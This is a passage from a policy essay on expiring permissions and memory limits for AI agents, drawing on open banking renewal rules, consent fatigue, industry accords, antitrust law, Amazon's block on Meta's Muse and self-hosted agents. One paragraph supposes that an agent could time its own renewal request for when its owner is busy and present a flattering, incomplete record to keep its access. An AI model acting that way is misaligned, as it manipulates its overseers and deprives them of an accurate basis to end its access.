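Some of the lost customers were people the rule was meant to disconnect, such as somebody who tried a budgeting app in January and had forgotten about it by April. Open Banking was more concerned about people like the business owner who forgets to renew, and whose accountant then can't see the accounts and files the tax return late. The figures count both as lost customers. One provider surveyed its customers about renewal, but only those who had completed it, so the survey couldn't explain why the others had not.

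Open Banking proposed a better way to measure renewal outcomes, with separate counts of renewals that were completed, overdue, or cancelled by customers when reminded. Overdue renewals are counted separately from cancellations because an overdue customer may be on holiday and not have decided to cancel. An AI company with expiring mandates could publish the same three counts, along with the number of overdue users who came back within a month.

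Losing even a small share of customers at each renewal adds up when renewals are frequent. The next table shows how many of the original customers would remain after a year if the same share left each time.

| Share lost at each renewal | Renewal every 90 days | Every 180 days | Once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 76% | 87% |
| 20% | 41% | 64% | 80% |
| 40% | 13% | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% | 50% |

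These are simple projections, and real losses would probably slow as the least interested customers left first. A longer gap between renewals could also make each request easier to overlook. Still, the table shows why companies objected to how often customers had to renew, as well as to the effort each renewal took.

Open Banking estimates that between May 2018 and July 2019, about 2.3 million of the 4.2 million successful consent requests under the first version of its standard renewed access that had expired. But several companies, including technology giants with tens of millions of customers, told the standards body that the renewal requirement made them very reluctant to enter the market.

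### Three ways to loosen the rule

In January 2021, the FCA consulted on ending the banks' 90-day re-authentication checks. Of the 90 responses, three opposed the change and two wanted the regulator to go further. Consultations like this mostly attract companies with a stake in the outcome, so the count is a poor measure of what customers wanted.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, accepted that renewing permission for every account every 90 days was too cumbersome for many people, but argued that "some level of friction for consumers is desirable". It suggested lengthening the interval to six months or a year and having banks remind customers every 90 days who was using their data. Access would still end if people didn't renew, which the Panel thought would protect inactive customers and those less comfortable with technology.

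The FCA's final rules, announced that November in *PS21/19* (2021), kept the 90-day interval but moved renewal from the bank to the app. A bank needs to check the customer's identity only when an app first connects. The app must then ask at each renewal whether the customer still consents. One answer can cover several accounts, according to PwC's *FCA clarifies safeguarding and SCA requirements for payment and e-money firms*. Wilson estimated that renewal for a customer with several banks would take less than a minute instead of ten. Duncan (2021) reports that people in the industry hailed the decision as a "huge win".

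If the customer doesn't answer, the app must stop collecting data, but it can prompt them again and resume once they agree. According to Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*, the new rules took effect in March 2022, with a transition period until 30 September.

The EU's amended rules set a longer interval of 180 days, with renewal still done through the bank, and providers largely adopted this by 25 July 2023, according to *UK vs EU Open Banking Consent*, a guide from the accounting software vendor SaasAnt. The EU also made the exemption mandatory, so a bank can no longer require an identity check every time an app collects a customer's data.

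A US rule would let a company collect a customer's financial data for at most a year after the customer's most recent authorization, but this limit has never been applied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed the rule in October 2024 under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives people a right to their financial data. If the customer didn't renew, the company would have to stop collecting the data. It would also have to stop using and keeping what it already had, unless it still needed the data to provide what the customer had asked for.

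Banks challenged the rule immediately. A federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing it, finding that the rule probably exceeded the Bureau's authority (Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026*). The rule's compliance dates have been on hold since 29 October 2025 (the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*). In August 2026 the Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review (Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*). Much of the argument has been about whether banks may charge for access, so the rule's troubles are weak evidence of whether customers or companies would tolerate a yearly renewal.

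| | Original 90-day rule | UK since 2022 | EU since 2023 | US rule of 2024, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | One year |
| Who must obtain the renewal | Bank | App | Bank | App |
| What the customer does | Proves identity at each bank | Confirms consent, for several accounts at once | Proves identity at each bank | Gives a new authorization |
| If the customer does nothing | Access stops | Access stops | Access stops | Access stops and most stored data must go |

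Regulators made renewal easier, less frequent, or both, but a customer who does nothing still loses the connection in every case. The UK reform usefully separates a customer's identity from their wish to keep the service. The old rule relied on a password and a fingerprint to confirm that wish, although they only show who someone is. Asking whether the customer still wants the service, as the UK does, suits agents better, because the owner of an invoice agent rarely needs to prove their identity every quarter.

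This convenience weakened enforcement in the UK. Wilson expected banks to issue tokens with no expiry date, and apps don't have to tell the bank whether a customer has reconfirmed. If an app kept requesting data after a customer failed to reconfirm, the bank would keep supplying it. The FCA can punish such a company only if it learns of the violation.

Companies are still asking for less than the lighter rule requires, four years after the UK cut a ten-minute task to under a minute. In Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures*, an industry commentator calls for a review of the 90-day requirement because it adds friction and makes customers drop out. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, the government confirms that it will begin revoking the existing authentication regulations so that the FCA can write outcome-based rules.

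### Repeated requests and consent fatigue

Customers asked to renew permission four times a year may start approving without reading the request. The Financial Services Consumer Panel warned about this and asked the FCA to prevent people from ticking a box without understanding the implications. The customer-loss figures can't show whether this happens, because a higher renewal rate could mean either that people find it easier to keep a service they want or that they approve whatever appears on the screen.

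Research on security warnings suggests that attention fades quickly with repetition. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2015, Anderson and colleagues found that visual processing of a computer warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. Those warnings came minutes apart, though, and someone who sees a renewal request every three months may have forgotten what the last one looked like.

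For agents, the more serious problem may be the other requests that arrive between renewals. Suppose a Dot's owner approves forty small purchases in a quarter, nearly all of them sensible. By then, approving has become a habit, and the owner may treat a request to extend the Dot's access for another three months as one more routine approval. A renewal request should therefore look different from an everyday approval and list what the agent has done since the last renewal.

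Combining requests also helps. An owner with five agents, each connected to four accounts, would get 80 requests a year if each connection had to be renewed separately every quarter. One request per agent would reduce that to 20, and one screen covering all the agents would reduce it to four. But that screen would list 20 connections, and many owners would scroll past them to the button at the bottom.

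A company could check whether owners read the list by looking at what they change. If 300 of 1,000 owners have a connection their agent hasn't used for a year, and only three of them remove it at renewal, most of the 1,000 probably approved the list without reading it. This measure would be more useful to a regulator than the renewal rate, and the company could calculate it from its own records.

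### Where agents differ from bank feeds

The open banking figures probably overstate the revenue an AI company would lose. A budgeting app that can't see any accounts is useless, but a ChatGPT subscriber whose Dot stops watching a phone bill still has ChatGPT and still pays for it. This matters because, in the earlier two-company model, a company that limited persistence alone would be worse off after losing about 14% of its customers, and losing 13% at each quarterly renewal would pass that level at the second renewal. The open banking figures are a closer comparison for Meta, whose income from Muse depends on purchases.

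Competition could discourage an AI company from introducing renewals by itself, because customers could switch to a competitor that didn't require them. Open banking's 90-day rule applied to every provider that used the official connections, so customers couldn't avoid renewing by switching between those providers. Screen scraping did offer a way around renewals, and the provider that compared the two methods lost many more connections with the official method.

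A lapse in permission also causes more harm with an agent than with a bank feed. When a bank feed lapses, the app shows old balances until the customer reconnects. When an agent's permission lapses halfway through a refund claim, the shop's deadline may pass before the form is finished. A sensible expiry rule would let the agent finish or hand over work in progress but not start anything new. But the case for expiry is also stronger for agents, because a forgotten agent can send emails and spend money, while a forgotten bank feed can only read data.

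Ending an agent's access doesn't delete the data it has already collected. After a UK bank connection lapses, the app may still hold the transactions it collected, and only the storage limit in data protection law requires it to delete them eventually. An agent that loses access to a mailbox in June could still have a year of notes about the people who wrote to that address. Of the four rules, only the unenforced American one covers both access and retained data.

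Inactivity is also harder to detect with an agent than with an app. The Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted apps to lose access to the data of inactive customers, and an app can record when a customer last opened it. An always-on agent keeps running whether or not anyone uses the results. A test of inactivity would have to be based on what the owner does, for instance whether they have opened a report, answered a question or changed an instruction in the past three months.

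Finally, the bank that showed the renewal screen had no stake in the answer, but an agent could write its own renewal request. It could ask on a Friday afternoon when the owner is busy, or begin with the £4,000 it recovered and leave out the customer it offended. As noted in the discussion of short mandates, an agent whose goal extends past its end date has a reason to do this, and so does the company that earns money from the agent. The UK's version of the rule already lets the app that wants the data ask for renewal. For agents, a fixed form with a complete record of actions would be safer, preferably sent by whoever controls the account and can switch off the agent's key.

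## Industry agreements, platform gatekeepers and self-hosted agents

Email providers and online shops control the accounts that AI agents use, so they could make an agent's access expire without waiting for a law, much as a bank can cut off a budgeting app that reads its customers' accounts. AI companies could also agree on a limit among themselves. Either kind of limit would only partly cover agents that people run on their own computers.

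### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Dots, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor and control its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

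The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that gain unintended access to technical systems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text. None of the four commitments mentions memory, running time or expiring permissions. The closest is the clause on unintended access, which an invoice agent arguably breaches if it still reads the firm's mailbox after its mandate has ended. However, the accord doesn't require mandates to end.

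The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all offer personal agents, so these meetings could in principle produce a shared limit. Amazon and Microsoft, however, did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both promise a 90-day limit on memory and pass their separate audits even if only one deleted the summaries made from old notes.

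Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed broader measures earlier that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The proposals concern how fast companies develop new models, and a company could follow all of them while selling an agent with no end date. But evaluators with enough access could check whether deleted information is really gone, which the ForgetMeNot auditors could not do.

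Seven companies had made an earlier set of promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A promise about persistence with the same scope would not cover a cheap, less powerful model that checks a phone bill every day for ten years.

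*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without publishing evidence, but its rivals can't distinguish that from breaking them.

Government review doesn't help companies enforce an industry agreement if the results stay secret. If a reviewer found a breach and told only the company responsible, its competitors could not respond. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems.

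### Why a joint limit could break competition law

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for coordinating with Daimler on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid used to remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, but the Commission objected that they had removed the uncertainty about whether a rival would try to clean its exhaust better than the law required.

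AI companies that agreed on a 90-day memory would also be restricting a feature they could compete on. They would argue that the limit protects people, but American courts have been sceptical of such defences. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it claimed that competition over memory made assistants dangerous.

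In the two-company model, a joint limit is profitable partly because customers who want a longer memory have no other supplier. A competition authority could also present the model's figures as evidence of a cartel.

If companies agreed only on a default that memory expires after 90 days, which users could extend, they could still compete to offer the best long memory. A ban on longer memory would prevent that competition, so it would be much harder to defend. European law also exempts some agreements that restrict competition if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restrictions go no further than necessary.

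A standards body can lower the risk further. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and the standard is available to all on fair terms. Voluntary compliance protects competition, but it also lets a company ignore the standard whenever a rival's agent starts winning customers.

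The body could still define what a company must do before it advertises a "90-day memory", including whether it must delete summaries and profiles. Customers and regulators could then hold companies to the definition.

Membership in standards bodies also matters. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a standards association so that they could vote down plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to the steel makers. Large AI companies could similarly write a memory standard whose certification only they could afford, so open-source projects would need a say in it.

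The safest route is for a government to impose the limit, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't colluding. American companies can also lobby together for such a requirement without breaking antitrust law. A president's signature on a voluntary accord doesn't protect them from antitrust liability.

In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also consulted on how an agent should identify itself and prove what its user has authorized. This work seems a more promising way to limit persistence than a direct agreement on how long memory should last. If an agent had to present a credential showing who sent it and when its permission ends, websites could refuse expired credentials without companies having to agree on how long permission should last.

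### Amazon's block on Muse

Websites can already block agents for their own reasons. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use its store, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' credentials. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and showing people products without taking their shopping history into account.

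Amazon's terms require an agent to include identifying text in its requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Meta puts them in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* adds that this includes passwords people type into the browser themselves. Both companies could be right, since Amazon objects to the storage and Meta is describing what the model can see.

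None of Amazon's published complaints is about how long Muse remembers or runs. The closest is its complaint about the stored password, which would let Muse return to the account months later. Making Muse's connection to Amazon expire every quarter would address that concern, but Amazon has not publicly proposed this.

Amazon also has a large commercial reason to keep Muse out. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its yearly revenue (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*), and an agent can go straight to a product without looking at an advertisement. Amazon's executives also worry that shopping agents will weaken its relationship with customers. The company has its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says more than 400 million customers used in the past year (*Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan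 Blokir Muse*, 2026).

By late November the two companies were negotiating over access. Herrera reports that the main issues were search results and advertising, and that both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Jassy said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". This suggests that Amazon might accept Muse if the terms were good enough, even if it has concerns about how the agent handles passwords.

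Amazon would probably welcome a limit on how long Muse keeps order histories. An agent with three years of someone's orders could use them to work out which razor blades they buy and how often, then order the blades from Walmart instead. Amazon could demand that Muse delete order histories after 30 days, while Amazon kept its own records indefinitely. That would give the customer some extra privacy but make leaving Amazon harder.

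Amazon's block did not stop Muse from gaining users, even though many of them wanted the agent for shopping. AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026) notes that Walmart and Best Buy had signed on as early partners. Nobody outside Meta knows how many more people would have joined if Muse could shop on Amazon. TechSpot reports that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, which would at least keep those companies from gaining an advantage over Meta.

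### Who is using the website, the person or the company?

Amazon's legal power over agents depends partly on where the agents' software runs. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In March 2026 a California judge barred the assistant from Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had gathered, according to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*. The judge relied on a 2016 ruling that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. The order never took effect, because higher courts suspended it during the appeal.

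On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorized access to computers. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It also thought the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

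Muse, by contrast, has a dedicated virtual machine and keeps running after the user closes the app, as Shivam describes in *Chatbots to always-on AI*. If that machine connects directly to Amazon, a court could find that Meta, rather than the user, is gaining access. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may therefore protect an agent on someone's laptop more than one in a company's data centre, although the second is easier to supervise.

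The ruling left Amazon free to block agents by technical means. Amazon can also sue over its terms of service, as Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) points out. In September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law.

### Apple's seven-day limit

Apple went further than Amazon by imposing an expiry date on data that other companies store. Websites use cookies, small pieces of data saved in the browser, to recognize returning visitors. In 2019 Apple's Safari browser began deleting cookies seven days after a page's scripts created them, and in 2020 it extended the limit to nearly everything else that scripts can store. Someone who looks at shoes on a website and comes back ten days later may therefore appear to be a new visitor.

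For most of this storage, the clock counts only days on which the person uses Safari, so a user loses none of it during a two-week holiday without the phone. A tap or click on the site restarts the clock. A similar rule could protect the woman with arthritis described earlier. If the clock on her assistant's memory ran only on days when she opened the assistant, she would not lose her record during a month in hospital.

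Trackers soon found ways around the limit:

- Safari's cap on cookies applied to those that scripts created, so companies had the website's server set them instead.
- Some websites gave a tracking company an address within their own domain, such as metrics.shop.example, which made its cookies look like the shop's. Apple extended the seven-day cap to many of these in 2020 and to some further disguises in 2023.
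- A shop that persuades visitors to sign in can recognize them by email address and hardly needs browser storage at all.

Makers of AI agents would have similar options. If a shop required an agent to delete order histories after 30 days, the agent could delete the orders but keep a conclusion such as "buys size 42 shoes every spring." It could also read the history again on day 31 if it still had access.

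Apple's cap has now lasted seven years, longer than almost any of the limits that AI companies placed on themselves. Google did not adopt an equivalent in Chrome, which has far more users, and dropped its plan to phase out third-party cookies. Apple could act alone because its cap mostly hurts advertisers and website owners. A user whose web app lost its saved files might be annoyed, but few people would switch browsers because advertisers had lost data about them. By contrast, a company that limits its own assistant's memory takes away something its customers may value.

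Platforms that limit other companies' agents also have a conflict of interest when they offer their own. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority accepted the prompt's aim but found that Apple had made consent needlessly complicated for other companies' apps. If Google made outside agents renew their access to Gmail every quarter while exempting its own Gemini Spark, it could expect a similar complaint.

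### Employers and insurers

An employer has less of this conflict, because its staff's mistakes harm it and it usually doesn't sell a competing agent. OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise workspaces switch Dots off and decide how long it keeps conversations. An administrator can therefore impose something close to memory expiry on thousands of people without losing a customer. But the rule covers only those workspaces, and an employee who finds it annoying can use a personal account at home.

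Insurers could influence more firms. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. A firm without this cover has more reason to limit what its agents do. No insurer appears to offer better terms for agents whose permission expires, perhaps because nobody has the claims data to price the difference.

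### Agents that people host themselves

OpenClaw, the open-source agent, stores its memory on the user's computer, where no company can make it expire. European data protection law doesn't limit how long private users can keep that memory either, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. A design firm that used OpenClaw to chase unpaid invoices would still have to comply with the law.

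Other companies can limit an OpenClaw agent only where it depends on their services:

| Limit | Who can impose it on OpenClaw | How the user can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory expiry | Only the user | No need to |
| Cap on run length | The model provider, through usage limits | Pay more, change provider or run an open-weight model |
| End of access to an account | The service that holds the account | Let the agent sign in through a browser with a saved password |
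| Re-authorization | The service that holds the account | The same |

Google's rules for outside software show how much an account provider can restrict an agent's access. When someone registers a personal project with Google to connect an agent to Gmail, the project starts in "testing" mode, in which the permission expires after seven days. This limit is much shorter than the 90 days that budgeting apps complained about, and it applies wherever the agent runs, but the user can remove it by changing the project's status to "production". Google also cancels a permission that has gone unused for six months, but an agent that checks the mailbox every morning will never trigger that rule, even if its owner has forgotten the agent exists.

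Model providers have restricted OpenClaw mainly to control costs. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run it on flat-fee Claude subscriptions, though they could still pay by usage. Users who object can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, which is usually weaker but which no supplier can cut off. The provider also receives whatever memories the software sends with each request. It can delete its own copies, but the originals stay on the user's machine.

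Governments have acted on security grounds. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had warned state-owned companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. A government can enforce such a rule in a bank because administrators control the machines. Checking private laptops would be impractical, and if the rule were meant to protect privacy, the checks would undermine it.

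Limits on commercial assistants can still be useful even though people can run OpenClaw themselves, just as restaurant hygiene rules protect diners without covering home kitchens. Most people probably won't maintain their own agent, because they would have to install it, pay for a model and repair it. Those who do bear more of the risk themselves, but an agent that handles invoices may also keep notes on debtors, who had no choice in the matter.

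A business that sells ready-made OpenClaw agents would be a bigger problem, because it could offer unlimited memory to people with no technical skill. To cover such a business, a rule would have to apply to anyone who runs an agent for paying customers, even if the software is free. That rule would not cover a company that sells a small computer with OpenClaw already installed and never sees the customer's data.

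### Visible breaches, few companies and a cost for cheating

Longer memory attracts customers only if they notice it, so a rival or journalist could also notice when a company broke an agreed limit on memory to win users. An assistant that mentions a user's holiday from last year, for example, has clearly kept a record of it. A company that quietly kept old chats to train models or target advertisements would be much harder to catch. If that data were worth $5 a year per customer and inspectors found the breach one year in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $50 per customer to deter it. If they found it every other year, the penalty would only have to exceed $10.

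An agent's access to accounts is easier to monitor than its memory because the company that holds the account issues the permission and can see when it was last renewed. Access is also easier to control through a few companies. Google and Microsoft provide email to a very large share of businesses, and an invoice agent without a mailbox is nearly useless. If both companies made agents' access lapse every quarter unless the owner renewed it, the rule would cover most business agents, including many that run on OpenClaw. An agent whose access was not renewed would immediately stop receiving email.

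They would also have to block agents that sign in with a saved password, or the limit would mostly inconvenience honest developers. Google and Microsoft compete for email customers and both offer agents, so they could not safely agree on the quarterly term in private. Each could adopt it separately, or they could develop it through an open standard. Either way, each would have to apply it to its own agent and give up some of the continuous use that makes those agents profitable.
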